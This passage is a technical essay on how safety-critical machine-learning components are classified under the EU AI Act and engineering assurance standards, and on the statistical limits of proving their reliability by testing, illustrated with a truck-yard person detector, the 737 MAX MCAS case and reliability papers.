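The European Commission's draft narrows this category in two ways. First, it limits the category to systems used by operators that a member state has identified as critical under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, a 2022 law on essential services. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's briefing, points out that the same system falls outside the category when any other operator uses it. A learned pressure sensor could therefore be high-risk at one water company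 but not at its neighbour, even though a burst main would be just as dangerous in both places.

The other limit concerns what the system does. It must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure, by performing one of six functions:

- detecting dangerous situations
- detecting a need for maintenance without which people or property could come to harm
- preventing harm
- controlling or limiting harm
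- mitigating its consequences
- controlling or supervising another system that performs a safety function

Tools that only inform, organise or optimise do not count as safety components. Examples are a system that analyses traffic flow without changing anything on the road and a program that predicts network load in a data centre. A system that adjusts traffic lights in response to traffic does count, as does a data centre's fire-alarm controller.

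For critical infrastructure only, tools that serve only cybersecurity are also excluded, such as a decoy system that lures attackers in order to identify them. For products, the European Commission would count a cybersecurity component as a safety component if its failure could endanger people. If the yard company used a learned model to screen truck updates for tampering, the model could therefore be a safety component of the trucks, while a similar model protecting a power company's network would not be a safety component of the grid.

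The examples for electricity show how hard the line is to draw. The European Commission includes a system that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about load, stability or shutdown. It excludes a system that detects anomalies in grid data for an operator to check, because this merely enriches the operator's decision. It also excludes a program that forecasts grid imbalances because the link between the program and any harm is not direct, although it accepts that a malfunction could affect grid stability and interrupt the electricity supply. Yet elsewhere in the draft, the Commission says that a provider cannot avoid high-risk status simply by adding a human to the process.

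Under the draft, assessors should also consider whether a backup system could prevent the harm. This is sensible for a tool that adds a little to existing protections, such as a program that predicts when a gas pipeline with independent safety systems will need maintenance. But if two systems back each other up, as the yard's cameras and radar might, an assessor could use each as a reason not to classify the other as a safety component.

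Under the draft, a system in critical infrastructure is a safety component "only if" it performs one of the six functions. Paragraph 1b, which now applies throughout the Act, has no such list and covers any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. The forecasting program might qualify under paragraph 1b if a power cut would endanger hospital patients. A final version will also have to deal with this difference.

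### For and against the narrower wording

The European Union justifies the amendment in recital 7 by arguing that providers could not tell from the old definition whether their systems were safety components, and that the high-risk class might therefore grow beyond what the risks justified. A home thermostat that learns when a family gets up is an obvious candidate for exclusion, because if it fails, the house is cold or the bill is high. Paperwork for such products costs money and takes up assessors' time without making anyone safer.

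The main objection is that the provider decides the intended purpose, and a harmless purpose can conceal a path to harm. The European Commission partly addresses deliberate evasion by judging the purpose from instructions, advertising and technical documents together. Excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service does not help a provider whose marketing promotes them. Honest providers can also miss a path to harm. In one of the draft's examples, a program makes a household gas appliance burn fuel more efficiently, but its failure could produce carbon monoxide, a poisoning risk that the product description alone would not suggest.

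As defenders of the amendment can point out, the failure test covers this program, but only if someone applies it. A provider can determine the system's purpose from its own sales material, but the failure test requires it to analyze the system's architecture and the ways it can fail. A provider that sees "efficiency" in the description and stops there will never do that analysis. Starting with the consequences of failure, as engineers do, makes that mistake less likely.

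The words "failure or malfunctioning" may not cover a system that is dangerous but works as designed. When the yard's scheduler sent trucks past the loading docks too fast, nothing had broken, so on a strict reading it had not failed. The European Commission reads the phrase more broadly, to include incorrect outputs, delays and gradual changes in performance. One of its examples is a crop-spraying system that takes too little account of people nearby. The Commission's reading would probably cover the scheduler, but courts do not have to follow it.

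### Later dates, and separate rules for machinery

Obligations for high-risk systems under Annex III, including those in critical infrastructure, apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Those for systems under Article 6(1) and Annex I apply from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. The European Union postponed the dates largely because the harmonised standards were late. Most of these standards are still missing. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, lists one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

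If a provider lawfully sells at least one unit of a model before the relevant date, it can keep selling identical units without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed significantly.

The July regulation moved the Machinery Regulation from Section A of the AI Act's Annex I to Section B, where only a few of the Act's provisions apply directly. Article 6(1) is one of them, so the AI Act still determines whether an AI system in a machine is high-risk. The Commission must add health and safety requirements that reflect those of the AI Act to the Machinery Regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. This arrangement is meant to spare manufacturers two overlapping sets of rules. Manufacturers cannot know the exact wording of the new requirements until the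 Commission adopts them, but a machine that follows the AI Act's harmonised standards will be presumed to comply.

### The detector and the scheduler under the legal test

Suppose machinery law covers the yard's trucks, since they never leave the fenced site. (Vehicles for public roads need a different approval.) The person detector is a safety component on both tests because its purpose is to prevent injury, like that of the vision system that stops the robot, and missing a person could endanger health. The fourth question determines whether it is also high-risk. On the European Commission's reading, it is high-risk if the detector or the trucks belong to the categories in Annex I of the Machinery Regulation that need third-party assessment or the standards-based alternative. Otherwise, it is a safety component but not a high-risk AI system.

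The scheduler is not a safety component as long as it only assigns trailers and the company's assumptions about cargo and crossing rates hold. Its purpose is then service efficiency and its failures cost money, and the Commission does not treat financial loss as endangerment. Running the scheduler on an office server makes no difference, because Article 6(1) can also cover remote services. Once the scheduler chooses speeds beside the docks, it falls under paragraph 1b, at least on the broad reading of "malfunctioning".

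If the yard company made that change without the manufacturer, someone would have to take responsibility for it. For other products, the European Commission points to Article 25, under which anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. But Article 25 is neither among the provisions that apply directly to machinery nor among those the Commission must carry over. The company would have to look in the Machinery Regulation to find out who is responsible.

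For these two components, the legal and engineering classifications mostly match. They can differ for other components, so "not high-risk" on a legal form is weak evidence of how dangerous a failure would be.

| System | Engineering class | Status under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written speed limit on a truck | Safety-critical | Probably outside the Act, because a fixed rule infers nothing |
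| Person detector on a machine that needs no third-party assessment | Safety-critical | Safety component, but not high-risk under Article 6(1) |
| Learned pressure sensor at a water company not identified as critical | Safety-critical if a burst could injure people | Outside the critical-infrastructure category, on the draft's reading |
| Learned safety component in nuclear energy production | Safety-critical | Outside the critical-infrastructure category, because nuclear law applies |

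The legal definition can also be broader than the engineering one. The European Commission counts psychological trauma as harm to health, which an engineer looking for physical injuries might leave out. In road traffic, it even counts a real-time translation tool for control-centre staff and drivers as a safety component, because a misunderstood instruction can make transport less safe.

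## From the consequences of failure to a required level of assurance

The label "safety-critical" and the legal term "safety component" both cover a machine that might break someone's foot and an airliner that might kill 300 people, so engineers can't use either to decide how much evidence a function needs. They therefore give each function an assurance level, a grade based on the consequences of failure that sets the rigour and evidence required. The main schemes come from aviation, industrial plants, the car industry and the US military. They all start from how bad the outcome could be, but differ in how they treat the frequency of the danger and the people who might prevent the harm.

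### Aircraft: levels A to E

Designers of large passenger aircraft list every function, ask how it could fail, and describe what each failure would do to the aircraft, its occupants and its crew. They then place each failure in one of five classes according to its worst effect. The class limits how often the failure may happen and determines the function's development assurance level. The software standard DO-178C sets a number of objectives for each level.

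| Class of failure | Typical effect | Highest rate per flight hour | Level | Software objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | A | 71 |
| Hazardous | A few serious or fatal injuries, or a crew too overloaded to be relied on | 10⁻⁷ | B | 69 |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, discomfort, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ | C | 62 |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³ | D | 26 |
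| No safety effect | None | No limit | E | 0 |

A rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour means one failure in a billion flight hours. Engineers can measure the rate at which hardware wears out, but software faults come from mistakes in development. The objectives in DO-178C are therefore meant to prevent or catch those mistakes, and the standard does not require developers to show that a program achieves a rate like 10⁻⁹. At level A, someone other than the developer must confirm that 30 of the 71 objectives have been met. ARP4754, the guideline for assigning levels, was last revised in December 2023 and still uses levels A to E.

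### Industrial plants: safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 bases the required level of assurance on the risk that people will tolerate. Suppose the pressure in a chemical tank would rise to bursting point once in ten years, and the owner will tolerate one burst in 50,000 years. The shutdown system has to make bursts 5,000 times rarer, so it may fail at most once in 5,000 demands. This probability of failure, 2 × 10⁻⁴, corresponds to safety integrity level (SIL) 3.

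| SIL | Probability of failure per demand, for functions needed at most once a year | Dangerous failures per hour, for functions needed more often |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Where nobody has good figures, assessors can use a risk graph instead. They judge how severe the harm would be, how often people are in the danger zone, whether those people could escape, and how likely the event is.

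Engineers calculate the hardware's failure rate and compare it with the table. For software, the SIL determines which development techniques they should use. The current edition dates from 2010. Voting on the software part of a third edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, closed on 13 November 2026. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

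### Cars: severity, exposure and controllability

ISO 26262 has three ratings for each hazardous event. Severity runs from S1 (light or moderate injuries) to S3 (injuries that people may not survive). Exposure runs from E1 (very rare situations) to E4 (situations that take up more than a tenth of driving time or occur on almost every trip). Controllability is C1 if at least 99% of drivers could avoid the harm, C2 if at least 90% could, and C3 if fewer could.

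The ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D, with D the strictest. The standard gives the levels in a table, but adding the three numbers produces the same result. A total of 10 means ASIL D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Below 7, ordinary quality management is enough.

Exposure depends on where the vehicle works. Becker, Nasser and Brewer (2020), in *Hazard and Safety Analysis of Automated Transit Bus Applications*, applied the method to city buses for the US Federal Transit Administration. They point out that vehicles in general rarely drive over a railway crossing, but buses on a route that includes one do so many times a day. They found no guidance in ISO 26262 on how to rate such cases. Similarly, a manufacturer's average figure for people near its trucks could be far too low for the yard, with its ten crossings an hour.

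The published edition of ISO 26262 is from 2018. A 12-week ballot on a draft of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* began on 14 October 2026. ISO is also revising the part that contains the rating method, under the new title *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3: Product development at the item level*.

### Military systems: autonomy as an input

The US Department of Defense published MIL-STD-882E in 2012 and amended it in 2023. For hardware, assessors combine severity with probability. The standard treats the failure probability of a single software function as too hard to estimate, so for software they combine severity with how much control the software has. This gives a software criticality index, where 1 is the most demanding.

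| Control the software has | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous: nobody and nothing can step in in time | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Semi-autonomous: an independent mechanism has time to step in, or a person must act at once on what the software displays | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Redundant: someone or something else must complete each command, with independent protections | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
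| Influential: a person uses its information but need not act on it to avoid an accident | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

This standard classes a single death as "catastrophic", whereas aviation generally uses the word only for many deaths. Index 1 requires analysis of the requirements, architecture, design and code, plus in-depth safety testing, while index 4 requires only safety testing.

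### Taking the driver away

Suppose a yard truck has a driver, and its automatic braking fails in a situation rated S3 and E4. If nearly every driver would notice and brake manually, the event is rated C1 and the braking function needs ASIL B. Without a driver, no one can brake manually, so the event is rated C3 and the same function needs ASIL D.

Becker and colleagues show how much ratings in practice can depend on the driver. Buses often scored higher than cars on severity and exposure, because they carry standing passengers and operate among pedestrians. Most of the buses' ASILs were still about the same as the cars', because trained bus drivers received a better controllability rating. Becker and colleagues warn that this offset may not hold for self-driving buses.

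Autonomy has a similar effect in MIL-STD-882E. Software that only shows a truck driver which aisles are usually quiet is classed as "influential" and gets index 3 because a death is possible. If the software drives the truck and nobody can intervene, it gets index 1. It also gets index 1 if a person must react immediately to prevent a death, so the chance of a last-second intervention does not change the index.

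A human supervisor can add risk. The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), which the Bureau of Indian Standards has adopted unchanged, discusses human supervision among its risk factors. One example is a driver who doesn't know that the road is icy, cannot see why the automated car is going so slowly, and takes over.

### MCAS: a classification that relied on pilots

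The Boeing 737 MAX had a flight-control function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which was conventional software with no ML. When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS read only one at a time.

Boeing classified unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two classes below catastrophic. It rated the failure "hazardous" only in extreme manoeuvres. In setting these ratings, Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the stabiliser movement, pull back on the control column, correct the trim and, if necessary, follow a memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser. It expected a response in about four seconds, one to recognise the problem and three to react. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to lower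 speeds and let one activation move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees instead of 0.6, but kept the "major" rating.

On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS repeatedly on Lion Air flight 610. The crew countered it more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing 189 people. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019 after another false sensor reading, and 157 people died.

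The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in September 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced the stabiliser movement but not the sensor fault that could cause it. In the real flights, the fault also made the control column vibrate and triggered warnings about speed and altitude. The pilots had to work out what was wrong amid these signals and did not respond as Boeing had assumed. Indonesian investigators found that the "major" rating had spared Boeing the more rigorous analyses required for hazardous and catastrophic failures. A US House committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and had judged the result catastrophic.

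The assumed response lowered the severity class, which reduced the scrutiny that might have exposed the assumption. The same could happen with a remote supervisor for the yard's trucks. If the company wants a lower assurance level because a supervisor can press a stop button, it should test real supervisors with the alarms and distractions that would accompany a real fault.

### Dividing a target among components

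A target for a whole system has to be divided among its possible failures. The aviation figure of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour came from such a division. Regulators started from a historical rate of about one serious accident per million flight hours and attributed about a tenth of those accidents to aircraft systems. That left one accident per ten million hours for all systems together. They assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share, one per billion hours.

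When any one of several failures is enough to cause harm, their rates add up, so each component is allowed only part of the total acceptable failure rate. When harm requires two components to fail together, their failure probabilities multiply, but only if the failures are independent. Suppose two detectors each miss one person in 1,000. If their misses were independent, both would miss the same person in one case in a million. If low sun or dark clothing makes the second detector miss a tenth of the people the first one misses, both miss one person in 10,000.

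A required assurance level can also be divided between elements. Under Part 9 of ISO 26262, which also covers the analysis of dependent failures, two sufficiently independent elements that each meet an ASIL D requirement on their own may both be developed to ASIL B, or one to C and the other to A. Similarly, for a catastrophic failure in aviation, two independent items may both be developed to level B, or one to A and the other to C. In both cases, the lower levels depend on evidence of independence. Two neural networks trained on the same photographs are poor candidates because they may fail on the same inputs.

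### Why the rigour tables stop short of a learned model

Once a coded function has a level, engineers can look up what to do. DO-178C lists objectives, and IEC 61508 has tables of techniques for each SIL, such as coding standards, module tests and formal proofs. The tables rely on a chain from written requirements to inspectable code, which a learned model does not have.

In *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, a paper from NASA's Langley Research Center, Goodloe attributes the problem to a lack of "actionable specifications", requirements precise enough to build and test against. Without them, testers cannot show that a classifier does what it should and nothing else.

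Measures of test coverage don't carry over well to neural networks either. For the most critical aircraft software, tests have to make every decision in the code, and every condition within it, come out both true and false. For the line "if a person is ahead and the truck is moving, brake", testers would vary both conditions. A neural network's code mostly multiplies and adds, with few such decisions, so a handful of images could exercise nearly all of it. Some researchers instead count how many of the network's neurons the tests activate. Goodloe considers high scores on this measure easy to achieve and not very meaningful.

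The annex of TR 5469 that reviews the IEC 61508 software tables finds that most of the techniques work for the libraries and machine code that run a model. Coding standards, however, are "very difficult" to apply to the model itself, and formal verification is hardly possible for a whole AI system. Testing against a stated probability of failure still applies if the test data suit the task. The yard company could therefore follow every rule for the detector's code and still know little about the millions of learned numbers that determine whether it recognises a kneeling mechanic.

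Even full compliance with the tables would not establish how often a working detector misses people. The draft third edition of ISO 26262 still excludes "nominal performance", which is how well a system does its job when nothing is broken. An ISO 26262-based study of automatic lane centring, done for the US road safety agency NHTSA, also left out perception failures that had no electronic cause. ISO 21448 covers such failures but has no table that converts an ASIL into a permitted miss rate.

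There are exceptions, such as Goodloe's example of ACAS Xu, which warns of aircraft collisions and recommends manoeuvres. Engineers already knew how to build collision avoidance by conventional means, so they can specify what a learned version must do. Goodloe would concentrate on applications of this kind until researchers find a way to derive specifications from data. That policy would be safe, but it would exclude camera-based person detection, the application for which yard operators have most reason to use ML.

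### TR 5469 and its successor

TR 5469, published in January 2024, is a first attempt to fill this gap. It is a technical report, so nobody can certify a product against it. It starts from the principle that the required level of functional safety is the same whether or not a system uses AI, so a developer cannot use the difficulty of verifying a neural network as a reason to ask for a lower SIL.

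TR 5469 offers an example of a classification with two scales. The first describes how a product uses the AI, and the yard supplies a case for each level:

- **A1:** AI in a safety-related system can make decisions automatically, like the person detector.
- **A2:** AI in a safety-related system makes no such decisions, like a model that only reports dirty camera lenses.
- **B1 and B2:** Engineers use AI only during development. B1 applies if the function they develop can make automated decisions, and B2 if it cannot.
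- **C:** AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, like a scheduler that changes how often people cross the trucks' paths.
- **D:** AI cannot affect the safety function because the two are kept apart, like a program that predicts tyre orders on an office computer.

The second scale describes the technology. In Class I, existing safety standards are sufficient. In Class II, they cover only part of the problem, but developers can identify extra methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction. In Class III, no adequate methods are known. Deep learning models are likely to fall into Class II or III. The report offers no suitable set of requirements for Class III technology at usage levels A1 to C. Developers can rely on existing standards for every class only at level D, which is also the only level where the report allows a model to keep learning in operation.

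The scheme helps the company see that its scheduler needs attention even though the scheduler is not a safety function. It is less helpful for the detector. To put the detector in Class II, the company must already know which extra methods would make it safe enough, which is what it wanted to find out. The classification also doesn't specify a miss rate or an amount of test data for each SIL.

ISO and IEC are preparing a three-part successor, TS 22440. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* project page describes Part 1 as requirements for use with existing functional safety standards. The proposal for Part 2, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, describes guidance from a joint working group of AI and functional safety experts. The third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, contains examples and was a committee draft when its comment period closed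 on 11 April 2026.

The new edition of IEC 61508 may not fill the gap either. Its list of changes includes a separate annex on "data driven systems", but in the 2010 edition this phrase meant systems that engineers configure with data, not models trained on data. Car makers have a more specific document, ISO/PAS 8800. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains that ISO/PAS 8800 adapts the ISO 26262 development cycle so that engineers assign AI-related safety requirements to the AI system. Engineers still have to decide what those requirements should be.

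### How many people may the yard's detector miss?

The yard company has to derive its detector's target itself. It decides that the trucks may cause at most 10⁻⁷ deaths per operating hour, and it assumes that one collision in ten is fatal. The trucks may therefore hit people at most 10⁻⁶ times per hour, or once in a million hours. People cross each truck's path ten times an hour, so a million hours contain ten million crossings. If every missed person is hit and no guard (a simpler component that checks or overrides the detector) steps in, the calculation is

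permitted miss rate = deaths allowed per hour ÷ (crossings per hour × deaths per collision)

= 10⁻⁷ ÷ (10 × 0.1) = 10⁻⁷

The detector must miss no more than one person in ten million. A miss means failing to detect someone in time to brake, so overlooking a person in one camera image is not necessarily a miss if the detector finds them in the next.

This is an upper limit, because it gives the detector the whole budget. The brakes and speed control can also fail. If the company reserves half the budget for them, the detector may miss at most one person in 20 million. Some people will jump clear, and if nine in ten did, the full budget would allow one miss in a million. But the calculation would then depend on human rescue again, and the company would need evidence that loaders wearing headphones, or mechanics on their knees, get out of the way that often.

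The target of 10⁻⁷ may sound stricter than it is. The fleet runs 100,000 hours a year, so the target allows one death per century. If 50 people shared that risk equally, each would have a one in 5,000 chance a year of being killed by a truck. Britain's Health and Safety Executive suggested in 2001 that the limit of tolerable risk was about one in 1,000 a year for workers and one in 10,000 for members of the public. The yard's figure is within the limit for workers but would be too high for a member of the public.

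The assurance schemes give the same function different grades. A limit of 10⁻⁶ collisions per hour is at the edge of SIL 2. ISO 26262 is for road vehicles in series production, but if the company borrowed its method, the function would get ASIL D, the top level, because a collision could kill someone, crossings are frequent and there is no driver. The grades differ partly because the SIL calculation starts from a tolerable rate of harm, while the ASIL table does not use one. The company should record both grades and their assumptions, but neither replaces the miss budget.

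The detector in the earlier example missed one crossing in 10,000, which is 1,000 times the acceptable rate of one in ten million. If each of its 100 misses a year led to a collision, about ten people would die annually. The company needs a far better detector or a guard that catches most of its misses. It also has to find out whether any feasible amount of testing could confirm such a low rate.

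## How much confidence testing alone can justify

The yard's trucks must cause no more than 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, and their detector must miss no more than one person in ten million. The obvious way to check is to run the trucks and count the failures. If there are none, the length of the run still puts an upper limit on the failure rate, but that limit is much higher than most people would guess.

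### What a clean record supports

Assume that a system fails at a constant average rate of λ failures per hour, and that what happens in one hour has no effect on the next. The chance of running for t hours without a failure is then

P(no failure in t hours) = e^(−λt)

The higher the rate, the less likely a clean run becomes. To find the highest rate that still fits a clean run reasonably well, set this chance to 5%:

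e^(−λt) = 0.05, so λt = ln 20 ≈ 3, and λ ≈ 3 ÷ t

With 95% confidence, t hours of operation without a failure support a failure rate of at most 3/t per hour. If the true rate were higher, a failure-free run that long would happen less than one time in 20. The same rule works for separate trials, so n crossings without a miss support a miss rate of at most 3/n.

If the fleet runs for ten days, or about 2,700 hours, without killing anyone, the upper limit on the death rate is 3 ÷ 2,700, or roughly one death per 900 hours. At that rate, the trucks would kill about 110 people a year. The managers surely don't believe their trucks are that dangerous, but ten days without a death don't rule it out.

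By the same rule, the company needs 3 ÷ 10⁻⁷, or 30 million, hours without a death to support a rate of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour. At 100,000 hours a year, the fleet would need 300 years. Counting misses instead would take 30 years, because the company needs 30 million crossings without a miss and the fleet has a million crossings a year. This is ten times faster because only one collision in ten is assumed to be fatal, which makes misses ten times as common as deaths. A single miss during the 30 years would raise the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and the company would then need 47 years in total.

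Testing is much better at exposing a bad detector. A detector that misses a person once in every 10,000 crossings, on average, has only a 5% chance of completing 30,000 crossings without a miss, and the yard has that many crossings in 11 days.

### Even odds

Managers may care less about a limit on the failure rate than about whether next year will go as well as this one. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) address this question in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* using Bayesian statistics, which treats probability as a degree of belief and updates it as evidence comes in.

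Picture an observer who starts out considering every failure rate equally plausible, which statisticians call a flat prior. After t clean hours, high rates look less plausible, and the observer's belief in each rate λ has the density t × e^(−λt). The chance of another s hours without a failure is the average of e^(−λs) over that belief:

∫₀^∞ e^(−λs) × t e^(−λt) dλ = t ÷ (t + s)

If s equals t, the probability is one half. After a year without a death, this observer therefore has even odds of seeing a second such year, and only a one in ten chance that the next nine years will all pass without a death. Under the same belief, there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 3/t, so the two approaches give the same 95% bound for a record without deaths.

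One objection to a flat prior is that nobody really thinks a truck might kill someone every minute. Littlewood and Strigini accept that people can quibble over how to represent ignorance, but they reply that such quibbles cannot close a gap of several orders of magnitude between what critical systems require and what testing can show.

### What the formulas assume

Both results hold only if the trials are independent. If a mechanic kneels in the same spot all afternoon and 20 trucks pass, the company can log 20 crossings, but it learns little more than it would from one. Its 30 million crossings have to vary in the ways that affect the detector's performance.

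The system must also stay the same. Hours that the trucks ran on last year's software count as evidence for this year's version only if it is at least as good.

Testing must also resemble real use. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a program's reliability is defined only for a particular environment, and they knew of no way to convert a reliability figure for one environment into a figure for another. The company's June demonstration did not resemble real use, because all its staff wore orange vests.

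Finally, someone has to notice a failure before it can be counted. Deaths are hard to overlook, but if the detector misses a loader who happens to step aside, there may be no record of it. A company that counts only the misses people report will underestimate how often its detector fails.

### Two warnings from 1993

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) applies these formulas to aircraft software. Software doesn't wear out, but it still has a failure rate because its inputs vary and a fixed flaw causes a failure whenever an input triggers it. The paper considers a requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, or an average of ten billion hours between failures. With 10,000 copies running day and night, testers would wait about 114 years on average to see one failure.

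They then considered whether testers could save time by fixing bugs along the way and extrapolating the improvement. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, 23 fixes would make the program reliable enough, but the 23rd bug would be so rare that testers would need about 340,000 years to find it.

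Testing tends to reveal the most common bugs first, so each improvement takes longer than the last. When Littlewood and Strigini examined test data from a command and control system, they found that total running time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

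Butler and Finelli allow that a feasible test can demonstrate very low failure rates if a system receives inputs rarely and testers can run each one very fast. The yard could do something similar with a simulator, where 30 million crossings at a tenth of a second each would take 35 days. But the result would apply to simulated people, and the company would need separate evidence that they are about as hard to detect as real ones.

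A good development process can't supply the missing confidence either. Suppose a manufacturer has used the same process for n products, and all of them met their targets. Littlewood and Strigini show that an observer with no other information should give the next product a (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2) chance of meeting its target. After ten successes in a row, there is still a 1 in 12 chance that the next product falls short. They conclude that even if engineers achieved such extreme reliability, they would not know it until the product had been in use for a very long time.

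Cars have to meet a less extreme standard, but they drive in less orderly conditions. *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND Corporation study by Kalra and Paddock, applied the same rule to self-driving cars. Crashes on American roads killed about 1.09 people per 100 million miles. Self-driving cars would therefore have to cover 275 million miles (three divided by that rate) without a death to show with 95% confidence that they are no deadlier than human drivers. A hundred test cars driving non-stop at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to do this. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, because that precision requires observing nearly 100 deaths.

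### Starting from more than ignorance

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) calculate in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that testing alone would take around 115,000 years to support a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, and over a century even with 1,000 copies of the system. Regulators nevertheless approve airliners, and the safety record of airliners suggests that they are right to. The paper explains that aircraft engineers have also checked the requirements, the design and the code. They may therefore already be, say, 95% confident that the software contains no dangerous faults, so testing only has to address the remaining 5% of doubt.

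The method for this is called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states a probability p that the system has no faults, and assumes the worst about everything else. If the system does have faults, it fails at some unknown rate λ, and the chance of another s clean hours after t clean hours is

(p + (1 − p) × e^(−λ(t + s))) ÷ (p + (1 − p) × e^(−λt))

The assessor uses whichever λ makes this chance smallest. That rate can't be very high, because the fault would probably have shown up in testing, or very low, because the fault would then be unlikely to cause a failure in the next s hours. For a forecast ten times as long as the test, the worst case is a fault that appears about once in four test periods. With p at 95%, the chance of completing those 10t hours without a failure is still at least 96%, whereas the observer with the flat prior would put that chance at one in 11.

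Bloomfield and Rushby summarize this as a tenfold gain, in which n hours without failure make another 10n likely. They add the idea of bootstrapping, or building confidence in stages. A new type of aircraft may need 10⁹ safe hours over its life, but only a few aircraft fly in the first year, so confidence for perhaps 10⁵ hours is enough to begin. Given the tenfold gain, that requires 10⁴ hours of testing, which is feasible. If the first year passes without failure, its 10⁵ hours justify confidence in the next 10⁶, and so on. The earliest passengers therefore depend most on the engineers' prior confidence.

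The confidence p needs its own justification. If p is 50%, the guaranteed chance of surviving the next 10t hours falls to about 60%, and if p is zero, the method gives no guarantee. For conventional software, the justification is reasoning that a reviewer can check. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that the method applies to systems with ML components, because nobody understands a learned model well enough to provide such reasoning.

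A more basic problem for the yard's detector is that p is the probability that the system has no dangerous faults, while the company's own target allows some misses. Hardly anyone would bet at 19 to 1 that a camera-based detector will never overlook a person.

### Estimating the miss rate from how people use the system

An assessor could replace "no faults" with a more modest prior belief, such as that the miss rate is within budget. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) try to provide grounds for such beliefs in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*. Some of them had already worked out how to combine prior knowledge with road-test results for self-driving cars, but had not settled where that knowledge would come from.

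The assessor starts from the operational profile, which describes how often each kind of input occurs in real use. The assessor then divides the possible inputs into small cells, within which the right answer should be the same, and estimates what fraction of each cell the model gets wrong. Finally, the assessor weights each fraction by how often inputs from that cell occur and adds the results to estimate the chance that the model misclassifies a random input.

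The yard company could do a crude version with three kinds of crossing. The figures here are invented.

| Kind of crossing | Share of crossings | Miss rate | Misses per ten million crossings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upright person, good light | 90% | 1 in 10 million | 0.9 |
| Upright person, dusk | 9% | 1 in 1 million | 0.9 |
| Kneeling or crouching person | 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 10 |

The total is nearly 12 misses per ten million crossings, against a budget of one. Kneeling people account for most of the misses, so the company knows where to focus. It can also predict that if mechanics started kneeling twice as often, the total would rise to almost 22, even with no change to the detector.

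Dong and colleagues tried their method on simulated underwater vehicles, a physical ground vehicle and standard datasets. The method uses test data more efficiently than counting failures, because one image can provide evidence about its close neighbours. It also replaces the vague demand for "representative" testing with a profile that a reviewer can challenge.

To support a miss rate of one in ten million for upright people in good light, the company still needs either about 30 million independent samples of that kind or a convincing reason to generalise from fewer. The profile is also an estimate, and is probably weakest for the unusual situations that matter most. In addition, the method gives an error rate per input, while the yard's budget is per crossing. A truck takes many images of each person, and errors in consecutive images are unlikely to be independent.

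Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, define an assurance measure, a number for how confident anyone should be, at a given moment, that the system is doing what it should. Their example is an unmanned aircraft taxiing along a runway. A neural network uses camera images to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline, and a conventional controller steers it back. The claim being assessed is that the aircraft stays within two metres of the line.

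Asaadi and colleagues built a statistical model of the whole loop. It uses the current image, the network's estimates and the aircraft's previous position to calculate the probability that the aircraft's true position is in each of nine ranges. The assurance measure is the sum of the probabilities for the seven ranges within two metres, and the model can also forecast it a few steps ahead. If a check flags an image as unlike the training data, the model no longer uses it as good evidence of the aircraft's position.

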